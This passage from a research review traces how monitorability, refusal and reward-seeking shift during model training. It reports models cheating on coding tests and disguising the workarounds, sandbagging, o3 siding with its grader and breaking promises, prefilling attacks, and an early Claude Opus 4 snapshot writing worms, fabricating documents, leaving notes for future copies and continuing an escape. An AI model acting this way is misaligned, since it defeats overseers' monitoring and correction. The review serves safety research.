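Monitorability sometimes fell during training. When Qwen3-4B trained only on science problems, it became slightly less monitorable on science questions and considerably less on code. The difficulty of the problems also mattered. The smaller model averaged 0.39 after 400 steps on easy mathematics, compared with 0.21 after hard mathematics. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model rarely solved the hard problems, so it got too little reward to settle into consistent patterns of reasoning.

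### A change of data within reinforcement learning

The same study includes a planned data switch. Xiong and colleagues trained both models for 600 steps without instruction-following data, then for 600 steps on that data alone. The instruction-following prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit. The table gives each run's peak score.

| Model | Without instruction following | Instruction following only | Full mixture | Switch to instruction following |
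|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.542 | 0.603 | 0.633 | 0.639 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 0.420 | 0.388 | 0.500 | 0.566 |

Training with the switch reached higher peak scores than training without instruction-following data, by 0.097 and 0.146. But it lasted 1,200 steps, while the other runs lasted 800, so it had more time to improve and more chances to record a high score by luck. A control run that continued to step 1,200 on the old data would separate the effect of the switch from that of longer training. For Qwen3-4B, training with the switch peaked only 0.006 higher than mixing in the same kind of data from the start, which is too little to favour a separate stage.

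Instruction-following data might help because it trains a model to attend closely to the prompt. In both models, monitorability tended to be higher at checkpoints that attended more to the prompt while reasoning and answering, and was usually lower at checkpoints that attended more to the reasoning while answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that the monitorability score could therefore give false reassurance. A model that mentions everything in its prompt will mention the hint, whether or not its written reasoning determines the answer.

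They checked this by changing the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changed too. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores usually did better on this test. The relationship was less consistent for the smaller model, so part of its gain may come from repeating the prompt more.

### OpenAI's frontier runs

Guan and colleagues, at OpenAI, measured monitorability during two much larger reinforcement-learning runs, for early versions of o3 and the coding model GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Their 13 tests cover more than hints. In some, the monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, has to identify which theorem a model used to solve a problem that has only a few known solutions. Others give the model impossible programming tasks, so it can pass the automatic checks only by cheating.

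In both runs, the average score rose considerably in the first steps and then stayed mostly level, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max's score also fell notably in the middle of training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the two runs as only two data points, but they show the same early rise as the small models.

These changes largely followed the amount of reasoning the models wrote. Reinforcement learning may therefore raise monitorability at first mainly because the model writes more, which gives the monitor more text to examine. If so, the later fall in Codex Max would be due to its reasoning becoming shorter rather than harder to understand.

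Letting a model write more during training doesn't always help, though. Xiong and colleagues trained their smaller model on mathematics with different limits on answer length. The average score fell from 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens to 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192. They suggest that the longer limit encouraged diffuse or repetitive reasoning.

Guan and colleagues give several reasons why reinforcement learning could still damage monitorability. A length penalty rewards the model for compressing its reasoning, and ordinary language is an inefficient code. Rewards for how the final answer reads can also affect how the model writes its reasoning. Random noise in the gradients could change its language too. A new length penalty could take effect as soon as a developer introduces it, whereas noise would cause gradual drift unrelated to the training schedule.

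### A fall that was only noise

In the o3 run, the score on the sandbagging test dropped late in training because of a measurement error. The test gives a model a reason to answer badly on purpose, then checks whether a monitor can tell from its reasoning. The drop made it look as if the model had begun to hide what it was doing.

The model had almost stopped giving bad answers on purpose. The scoring rule kept every problem on which the bad answer appeared more often with the incentive than without it. Even if the incentive has no effect, chance will produce such a difference on many problems. The monitor then correctly finds no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning on these problems, but the score counts this as a miss.

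Guan and colleagues corrected the rule in April 2026. They now use the first 60% of the 30 answers collected under each condition to decide whether the incentive had a clear effect on a problem, and the rest to calculate the score. A chance result in the first group therefore can't inflate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems passed this test, so the researchers no longer report a score for that part of the run.

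Training that improves a model's behaviour can thus look like training that makes its reasoning deceptive. Xiong and colleagues published before this correction and also kept every problem with an apparent effect. They collected only four answers per problem with each hint, so some of the movement in their curves may have the same cause. However, they excluded any set of questions where the hints changed fewer than 5% of answers, which removes the worst cases.

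### Models that write less

Later results on OpenAI's tests are less encouraging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Most of the gap came from Astra's shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of similar length, the gap largely closed in three test environments.

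Astra's reasoning could still be misleading in other tests. In a medical test, adding the patient's own diagnosis to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. A reader could follow this reasoning and still not learn what had influenced the answer. In impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe its workarounds as ordinary code organization, while Sol was more likely to describe its own as bypassing the constraint.

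The monitor in this comparison was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret its own reasoning more easily than Astra's. Guan and colleagues had already raised the possibility of such a bias when OpenAI's models monitor one another. The fall in monitorability was specific to the reasoning, since monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

These are finished models, so their scores can't show when monitorability fell. The system card does report that, during reinforcement learning, Astra became better at controlling what its reasoning looks like when instructed to, which previous models did not. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and was still investigating the cause. This ability makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence, but the model may not use it in ordinary work.

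Pretraining may be part of the cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models with lower perplexity can solve more problems without writing any reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the reasoning. A model might therefore learn to do without written steps in pretraining, then drop them when reinforcement learning rewards brevity. Its reasoning would then become less informative during reinforcement learning partly because of pretraining, much as late pretraining data affected how much refusal DPO removed from OLMo 2.

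### Rewarding shorter reasoning

The effect of a reward for brevity is easier to see in a controlled experiment. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, for 200 steps to reach correct answers with less reasoning. An AI judge scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so reasoning with a coverage of 2 and a legibility of 4 gets 2.83.

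| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

On each test, about 56% of the fall came in the first half of training. That is close to a steady decline, although three checkpoints are too few to rule out a faster drop in the first few steps. The scores stayed high throughout. The model had begun to leave out some of its working, but most of its reasoning remained complete and readable by the judge's standard.

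### Training stages meant to raise monitorability

Anwar and colleagues then tried to repair the damage with a further training stage. Its reward measures how much the reasoning tells a reader about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning, each followed by an output. Let pᵢ be the probability of output i after its own reasoning, and p̄ᵢ its average probability after all the pieces of reasoning, including its own. The reward for pair i is

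$$r_i=\frac{1}{\ell_i}\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}$$

where ℓᵢ is the length of the output. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of three alternatives. The average is 0.275, and the reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the output is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero, because the reasoning says nothing about which answer is coming.

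The researchers capped the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning so that training would focus on the rest. They also penalized the model for changing the outputs it produces after a given piece of reasoning. Without that penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

Starting from the most compressed model, the new stage recovered 56% of the lost score on GPQA-Diamond and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score and kept 73% of the reduction.

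The method also helped with a small coding model that often cheated on its tests and whose reasoning rarely showed it. The share of cheating solutions that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Cheating fell from 86% of solutions to 27%. Simply rewarding longer reasoning produced reasoning of about the same length, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of cheating solutions, so greater length doesn't explain the improvement in this case.

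Fu and colleagues, at Yale, trained models more directly to explain how hints and other added information affected their answers. They tried three methods:

- SFT on reasoning that the model had written with extra guidance about explaining the hint's role
- reinforcement learning with an AI monitor's judgments as part of the reward
- self-distillation, in which a guided copy of the model scored the student's own reasoning token by token

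They applied each method to three models and tested the results with three monitors. The usual score rose in all 27 combinations, and the score based on their lower bound rose in 26. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30.5 points out of 100. The choice of bound sometimes changed the conclusion. On one set of logic questions, the usual score rose by 12.5 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6.2.

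The reinforcement-learning reward could make deception and deliberate underperformance more common as well as easier to detect. A model earned 4 points when it followed a hint and said so in its reasoning, lost 2 when its reasoning and answer disagreed about the hint, and scored 0 otherwise. It therefore scored higher by following a hint openly than by ignoring it, and some of the training prompts encouraged it to deceive someone or underperform on purpose.

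Developers disagree about whether to train on the reasoning. OpenAI aims to avoid strong direct pressure on it, out of concern that a model would learn to write what its graders want to see. Anwar and colleagues argue that their method reduces this risk because it uses no monitor that the model could learn to satisfy. After accounting for length, they found no meaningful increase in the compressed model's control over its reasoning. Fu and colleagues used a monitor's judgments and did not test whether the gains hold when a model has an incentive to conceal its reasoning.

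Both teams measured monitorability soon after the training meant to improve it. Anwar and colleagues say further work is needed to establish whether the gains survive continued training. In OLMo 2, training on 500 million tokens of web pages was enough to remove the protection that safety text had given to refusal. A later round of reinforcement learning that rewards brevity could similarly undo the gains from a monitorability stage, so a developer who adds such a stage should either put it last or test the reasoning again after any later training.

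## How much does behaviour change while the schedule stays the same?

Some behaviours swing widely during ordinary pretraining, far from any planned change. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen et al., May 2026) reports that OLMo 3 32B scored 81% on one arithmetic test after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. If the developers had introduced new data at 2.18 trillion tokens, most people would probably have blamed it for the drop.

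Behaviour also changes during reinforcement learning, though apparently more gradually. A developer who tests only around transitions could miss both this drift and the swings seen in pretraining. However, those swings were measured with simple tests of base models, and nobody seems to have shown similar swings in refusal.

### Tempting patterns and right answers

Wen and colleagues followed OLMo 3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters and Apertus at 8 and 70 billion. They left mid-training and long-context training out of their main results, so every checkpoint in those results was trained on randomly shuffled data. The learning rate hardly changed during the swing either. A cosine schedule 6 trillion tokens long lowers it by about 1% between 2.17 and 2.21 trillion tokens.

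Each test sets a tempting answer against the right one.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | Question | Tempting answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped | Label "a smile on your face" | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | Algebra problems that all have the answer 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
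| Truth | Claims that are obviously true or false | Is the North Star the brightest star in the night sky? | True | False |
| Intuition | None | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Persona | 90 facts about a historical figure, without the name | Who is your doctor? | None in particular | That person's doctor |

The swing from 81% to zero came from the successive-answers test. A model that always continues the sequence gets every question on that test wrong, however good its arithmetic is, so the zero doesn't mean the model had lost the ability to subtract.

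The truth test comes closest to measuring honesty, though a model that endorses a misconception may be mistaken rather than dishonest. The models switched between judging claims by whether they were true and by whether they sounded true. Wu and Wei used their truth probes to compare the ends of stages, which would miss swings like these in between.

Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned many checkpoints and tested how far the new training generalized. In one experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then asked ordinary questions, such as what to do about an annoying husband. This training can make a model give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. The strength of the effect also rose and fell suddenly from checkpoint to checkpoint. Strong generalization is bad for safety in this test because the model carries bad behaviour over from code to advice,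 so a checkpoint that does well on the six main tests is not necessarily safer to fine-tune.

### Is it noise?

Sampling error can't explain a swing of 81 points. Even with 100 questions, the standard error of an 81% score would be about 4 points. As a further check, Wen and colleagues ran ten ordinary tests the same way, including sentiment classification, mathematics problems and general knowledge. Accuracy followed a smooth curve on all ten.

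Small changes in probability can also produce large swings in accuracy or in a measured refusal rate. Wen and colleagues therefore plotted both accuracy and the difference between the probabilities of the right and tempting answers, and concluded that the swings were not an artefact of the scoring. However, the 81% and 0% are accuracies, so the underlying probabilities may have changed less than these figures suggest.

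They also considered whether the weights were jittering from a high learning rate. They gave checkpoints of the 32B model one extra training step on a random document, using the saved optimizer state. The probabilities barely moved, even at a learning rate of 0.01, over 30 times OLMo 3 7B's peak. They then averaged the weights of five consecutive checkpoints, which should cancel much of the jitter. This made the swings on the successive-answers test smaller but did not remove them.

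Neither check rules out slow noise. In the flat directions of the quadratic model, weights wander over thousands of steps, and one extra step can't reveal movement that slow. Averaging five independent positions still leaves a fifth of the variance, so noise could account for some of what remained. The smooth scores on ordinary tests are only partial evidence against slow noise. Those tests included no strong temptation to answer wrongly, so a small movement in the weights was less likely to change the result.

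### Competing circuits

Wen and colleagues think the swings come from competition between circuits, which are groups of network components that carry out a computation together. Some circuits copy an earlier answer or continue a sequence, and a model learns these early in training. Others identify the task that the examples demonstrate. The network has limited capacity, and they think the text in each stretch of pretraining determines which circuits dominate.

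Differences between small and large models fit this explanation. Small models either moved towards the right answers slowly and unsteadily or never reached them. For example, they always scored below 50% when the labels on IMDB film reviews were flipped. Large models often solved this task but switched back and forth on harder ones.

A small experiment with the training data provides more direct support. Wen and colleagues continued pretraining a 32B checkpoint on three selections of text: one random, one chosen to favour pattern-following, and one chosen to favour solving the task. They chose the last two using how the model had changed during each stretch of pretraining. The successive-answers score kept swinging with random text, but each of the other selections kept the model's behaviour steady in the intended direction. Wen and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary, and it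 covered only one test.

The large effect of the choice of text is surprising, because large random samples from the same data should be almost identical. Suppose 1% of documents encourage copying and the average document has 1,000 tokens. Then 20 billion tokens contain about 200,000 such documents, and chance typically changes that number by only about 0.2%. Either a few unusual documents have a large effect, or the model was already close to a tipping point. In the second case, a planned change of data could have a much larger effect than random variation does. For example, the new mixture at the start of OLMo 3 7B's mid-training might push many behaviours past a tipping point at once.

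A checkpoint that follows the pattern on one dataset may still solve the task on another. For the flipped-label test, Wen and colleagues correlated scores on different datasets across checkpoints. The correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and below 0.1 between sentiment and topic classification. It was high only when the second dataset was a paraphrase of the first. Larger models were more consistent across datasets, but a developer still could not use one such test to certify a whole checkpoint.

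Measurements inside the network didn't help much in predicting test scores. The researchers tried several measures of how complex a model's internal solution is, and for each one they used the layer that predicted the scores best. The average correlations were between 0.45 and 0.54, but a random measure reached 0.4 when they chose its layer the same way.

### Two checkpoints and the same safety training

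The swings matter more for safety if they affect what a model learns later. To test this, Wen and colleagues picked two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well across the simple tests and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. They then fine-tuned both on the same 49,000 general examples from OLMo 3's post-training data and 1,000 safety examples.

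They then tried prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. If safety training has changed only how a model opens its answers, prefilling removes most of the protection. The 4.5-trillion-token checkpoint resisted these attacks much better than the later one. It also did better on graduate-level science questions after a separate round of fine-tuning on mathematics. On both tests, it also beat the checkpoints from the end of pretraining and the end of mid-training.

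In the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, two branches with different late pretraining data refused about equally often until DPO. Wen and colleagues found that two checkpoints can also respond differently to the same safety training when no planned change separates them, which is their study's closest link to refusal. A developer who runs safety training from a single base checkpoint may therefore get a better or worse result partly by luck.

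A few checkpoints can't establish how well the simple tests predict robustness, especially since the researchers chose the main pair for its extreme scores. Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, so the extra 400 billion tokens may have contributed to the difference. But when the researchers sampled a few more checkpoints around the pair, the one from 4.5 trillion tokens was still the best.

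### Would refusal swing this much?

The models in the main tests had not been through safety training, so they had little trained refusal to lose. A finished assistant is also much further from the point where a small shift changes its answer. Lowering the log-odds of refusal by 0.4 takes a model from a 55% chance of refusing to 45%, but only from 99% to 98.5%. If refusals swing like the arithmetic answers, the swings should mostly affect borderline requests, or models that have only begun to learn refusal.

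The swings were sudden only relative to the length of pretraining. Checkpoints were 20 billion tokens apart, or a few thousand training steps, so the score could have fallen steadily between them. The same number of tokens is a fifth of OLMo 3 7B's mid-training. The model's DPO stage lasts only about 1,200 steps, at a far lower learning rate, so a swing that takes thousands of pretraining steps may not have time to develop there.

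Even so, the result weakens any claim that a transition caused a shift. For example, Huang and Cai found that OLMo 3 7B's sycophancy jumped over the first 2,000 steps of mid-training. To judge how unusual that is, a researcher would need to know how much the score normally changes over 2,000 steps of pretraining.

### Regular phases in pretraining

A model can change abruptly while the schedule stays smooth. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic reported that, soon after training begins, small transformers suddenly get better at using earlier parts of their input. The improvement coincides with a small bump in the loss curve and with the appearance of induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it.

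Other changes seem to happen in much the same order in every model. As training continues, the probabilities a model gives to words resemble the frequencies of longer and longer word sequences. This pattern appears across more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with three architectures and 14 million to 12 billion weights. The frequencies of words and of these sequences, together with similarity of meaning to the context, account for up to 98% of the variation in the models' word-level predictions.

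Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found regular phases inside the network as well. They recorded the activations for the last token of 15,000 pieces of web text and measured how many directions the activations spread over. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, the effective number of directions is

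$$\exp\left(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\right)$$

If four directions have equal shares of the variance, this is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2.

In both OLMo 2 and Pythia, the number first fell quickly, then grew two- to threefold, then fell again as the activations concentrated along a few main directions. The loss declined almost steadily throughout. While the number was growing, Pythia models increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences in their training data. Their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, then rose suddenly, mostly during the second fall. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions improved steadily during both the growth and the second fall.

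Only the initial fall coincided with a feature of the schedule, the learning-rate warmup. Li and colleagues reproduced all three phases in a very small model trained by ordinary gradient descent. This required only that the classes differ greatly in frequency and outnumber the model's internal dimensions. Language models meet both conditions, because some tokens are far more common than others and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions. The later phases can therefore arise without any change to the data or learning rate.

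These phases are more predictable than the swings that Wen and colleagues found, because they occur in the same order across models. But they concern memorization and knowledge, and it isn't clear that refusal or honesty changes with them.

### How reinforcement learning changes traits it doesn't reward

Reinforcement learning can spread any trait that happens to accompany rewarded answers, such as mixing languages. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be the amount of the trait in an answer, T its average over the model's answers, and ω the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that depends only on the prompt and the answer,

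$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Suppose a model agrees with the user in 20% of its answers, and one training step multiplies the probability of each agreeing answer by 1.04. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the step multiplies those of the other answers by 0.99 on average. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.04 − 0.99) = 0.008, so agreement rises from 20% to 20.8%.

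If the same advantage persists, agreement follows an S-shaped curve. Starting from 1%, it rises only to about 1.3% in the first five steps. It takes about 65 steps to reach 20%, then another 28 to reach 50% and another 28 to reach 80%. A developer who tested just after reinforcement learning began would see almost no change, and would later find a steep rise in the middle of the stage with no planned change nearby.

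Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits became more common if they tended to occur in good answers and rarer if they tended to occur in bad ones. A trait that no answer displayed could not change. In this account, reinforcement learning acts on the tendencies that earlier training stages produced, which is one reason to expect the same rewards to affect two models differently.

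They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each run lasted 100 steps and rewarded only correct answers. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, which was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when the prompt suggested a different wrong answer. The changes calculated from the equation closely followed those they measured.

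This agreement is less impressive than a correct forecast would be, because the calculation uses each answer's probability after the step and so can only explain a change that has already happened. A developer can still use it to find out which traits training is favouring, by taking answers from one checkpoint and recalculating their probabilities under the next.

*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) might help with forecasting. It covered eight models and seven training algorithms. In each case, one dominant component of the weight changes accounted for over 99% of the improvement in reasoning and grew along a nearly straight line. The researchers extended that line from early checkpoints and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance. But they were predicting reasoning, not refusal, and steady weight changes can still cause a sudden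 change in refusal if the model is near a threshold.

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of drift in a much larger model. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know how far the model had become a reward-seeker, meaning that it acts on what it believes will be rewarded by the grader, the automatic process that scores its answers.

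Ordinary tests can't detect this while the grader and the user want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. If R is the share of a copy's programs that use style f, then

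$$\text{gap}=R(\text{grader prefers }f)-R(\text{users prefer }f)$$

A positive gap means the model leans towards what the grader prefers. Describing only the grader's preference would not have been enough, because a model might infer that users want the same thing. In early trials with a single authority, models trained to please someone else made this kind of inference.

The researchers repeated this with three style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. They also compared the grader with OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European regulation. The gaps in favour of the grader tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, though how strongly varied between tests. Gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat, so the model had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

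Another test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish its coding task without it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
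|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The result was similar in a test where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report. These honesty results cover only an early and a late checkpoint, so they can't show when or how quickly the change happened. The coding results include more checkpoints and look more like gradual change, but OpenAI may have changed the mix of tasks during the run.

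Fine-tuning on either version of the documents also made the model at the early checkpoint break its promise much less often than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. The comparison between the two copies accounts for this, but the rates don't show how often the original checkpoints would break a promise.

Reading the model's reasoning might not have revealed the change. On a separate set of tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about the grader at nearly the same rate, in 30 to 32% of their answers, even though the late one was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences. In a shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recommend checking for reward-seeking during training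 as well as after deployment.

They also tested the method on models with known tendencies. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each sided with the party it had been trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained another version to cheat for reward. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less, which matched Redwood's impression that it had learned to cheat less thoroughly.

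The drift towards the grader doesn't seem to occur in every model. vigji tried to repeat the experiment with OLMo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 4 December 2026). OLMo 3 7B Think had only 1,400 steps of RLVR, and a smaller model may have learned less about how graders work. Either could explain the difference from o3, as could something particular to the o3 run.

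### Variety and reward-seeking

Researchers have begun to work out when reward-seeking should spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying how different training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

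An invented example shows why. Suppose training adds 8 to the log-odds of reward-seeking, a strategy that earns reward in every task. A narrow habit that works in only one of ten equally common kinds of task gets a tenth as much practice, so it gains 0.8. If the habit starts at a log-odds of −2 (12%) and reward-seeking at −9 (0.01%), the habit ends at −1.2 (23%) and reward-seeking at −1 (27%). Reward-seeking becomes more common than the habit despite starting about a thousand times rarer. If there had been only one kind of task, the habit would have gained the full 8 and ended above 99%.

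*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with an earlier toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out rarer and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. If this holds for real models, adding new kinds of task partway through reinforcement learning might speed up the drift toward reward-seeking without causing a visible jump, so a test just after the change would miss it.

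Reinforcement learning can also change behaviour in jumps. Small agents learning to move around a simple grid can go through distinct strategies, making sharply fewer mistakes with each new one. The late drop in OLMo 3's instrumental behaviour during reinforcement learning may have been a similar jump, but the checkpoints were too far apart to tell.

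## When do developers test models during training?

OpenAI's formal rules mostly require tests before deployment, not when a model's training changes. But developers also test models earlier. Anthropic tests snapshots throughout fine-tuning, and in 2026 OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour during training. These tests have found serious problems, but most published results describe finished models, so outsiders rarely learn how refusal or honesty changed during training.

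### What triggers a test

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has two such documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own system for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets legal requirements and serves as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

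| Trigger | What OpenAI does | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Planned release of a frontier model | Runs its standard capability tests | Preparedness |
| New agent that substantially advances capabilities, even if only staff will use it | Runs its standard capability tests | Preparedness |
| Major change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights | Runs its standard capability tests if earlier safety reports no longer apply | Preparedness |
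| Update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | Runs its standard capability tests | Preparedness |
| Forecast of severe risk during development | Chooses a checkpoint and applies the framework to it | Preparedness |
| Updated model, or reason to think a model's risks have changed | May run lighter tests | Governance |
| Six months | Decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models | Governance |

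Only the forecast trigger clearly falls within training. The lighter tests could too, because OpenAI's risk assessment may take place at any point in a model's life. However, the company commits only to running them "from time to time". Neither framework's testing rules mention mid-training, context extension, SFT or DPO, though the Governance Framework cites further post-training as a reason to update the report on a model OpenAI has already assessed. Compute helps determine which models that framework covers, but not when OpenAI tests them.

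These tests also measure what a model can do, not whether it refuses. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. This makes sense for estimating the worst case, but the score could be the same even if the model had lost most of its refusals the day before.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also centres on release. As the company described it in 2025, the policy required comprehensive tests covering weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities before a frontier model's release. Anthropic now publishes risk reports under the policy's third version.

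### Snapshots during fine-tuning

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests on many snapshots of each model. Some had been through broad safety training. Others were "helpful-only" versions, with safeguards and harmlessness training removed. The rest were final release candidates. Anthropic generally ran every dangerous-capability test on every snapshot, with and without extended reasoning where possible.

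Some snapshots did better on weapons tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy, so Anthropic gave its decision-makers the scores of all the snapshots, not just the final model's. If the decision-makers go by the highest score, noise will make the model look more capable than it is. With five equally capable snapshots and a standard error of 3 points, the top score will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Overestimating a dangerous capability is an error on the safe side, but for refusal the cautious choice would be the snapshot with the lowest score.

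Anthropic also tested responses to harmful requests throughout fine-tuning and passed its findings to the team training the models. However, it published rates only for the finished models. Opus 4 gave harmless responses to 98.43% of clearly harmful requests, but readers can't tell whether that rate rose steadily, jumped early or dipped and recovered.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 likewise gives results for the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise. One exception is the model's awareness that something is grading its work, which increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar drift, increasingly siding with its grader. Anthropic also found the model's reasoning denser and harder to interpret than its predecessors'.

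### The early Claude Opus 4 snapshot

Apollo Research produced the best-known result from an intermediate snapshot when Anthropic hired it to test an early version of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests, the snapshot tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though these efforts would probably have failed. Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot, even internally.

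Anthropic had seen similar behaviour and thought much of it came from a simpler weakness. The snapshot was far too willing to follow harmful system prompts, the instructions a developer uses to set up a model for a particular use. Most of Apollo's tests used system prompts that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". In Anthropic's own simulations, early snapshots set up as shopping assistants for illegal markets ordered fentanyl and looked for weapons-grade nuclear material. When a system prompt asked for help selling sham medical products, the snapshots complied almost every time.

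While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, and the final model very rarely complied.

The omission was an unscheduled change to the training data. An ordinary test at the end of fine-tuning could have caught its effects, but only if the test included harmful system prompts. A test with only plain harmful requests might have shown nothing unusual, because the early snapshot normally had a strong tendency to refuse them. Anthropic doesn't think the missing dataset was the only cause, and nobody can say how much it contributed without a control run.

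The published results also do not measure how much the model improved, because Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. Anthropic judged from similar scenarios that the final model behaved roughly like its other deployed models.

Tests of an early snapshot also uncovered a problem that began in pretraining. The model sometimes referred to a fictional chicken company and to instructions to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. These references came from about 150,000 public transcripts of one of Anthropic's own experiments on deceptive AI, which had entered the pretraining data without the system prompts that explained the fictional setting. Anthropic added measures that largely eliminated the behaviour. A test at the end of pretraining might not have revealed it, because it appeared mostly with the experiment's unusual format or with questions about animal welfare.

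Anthropic found another problem too late to do much about it. If Opus 4 believed it had already begun escaping from the company's servers, it would usually continue. Ordinary training did little to discourage this, and Anthropic added targeted measures only near the end, so the behaviour largely remained in the final model. Anthropic judged the immediate risk low, partly because the model rarely started an escape itself. Still, the case shows that testing early leaves developers time to change the training.

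### Problems that appeared in internal use

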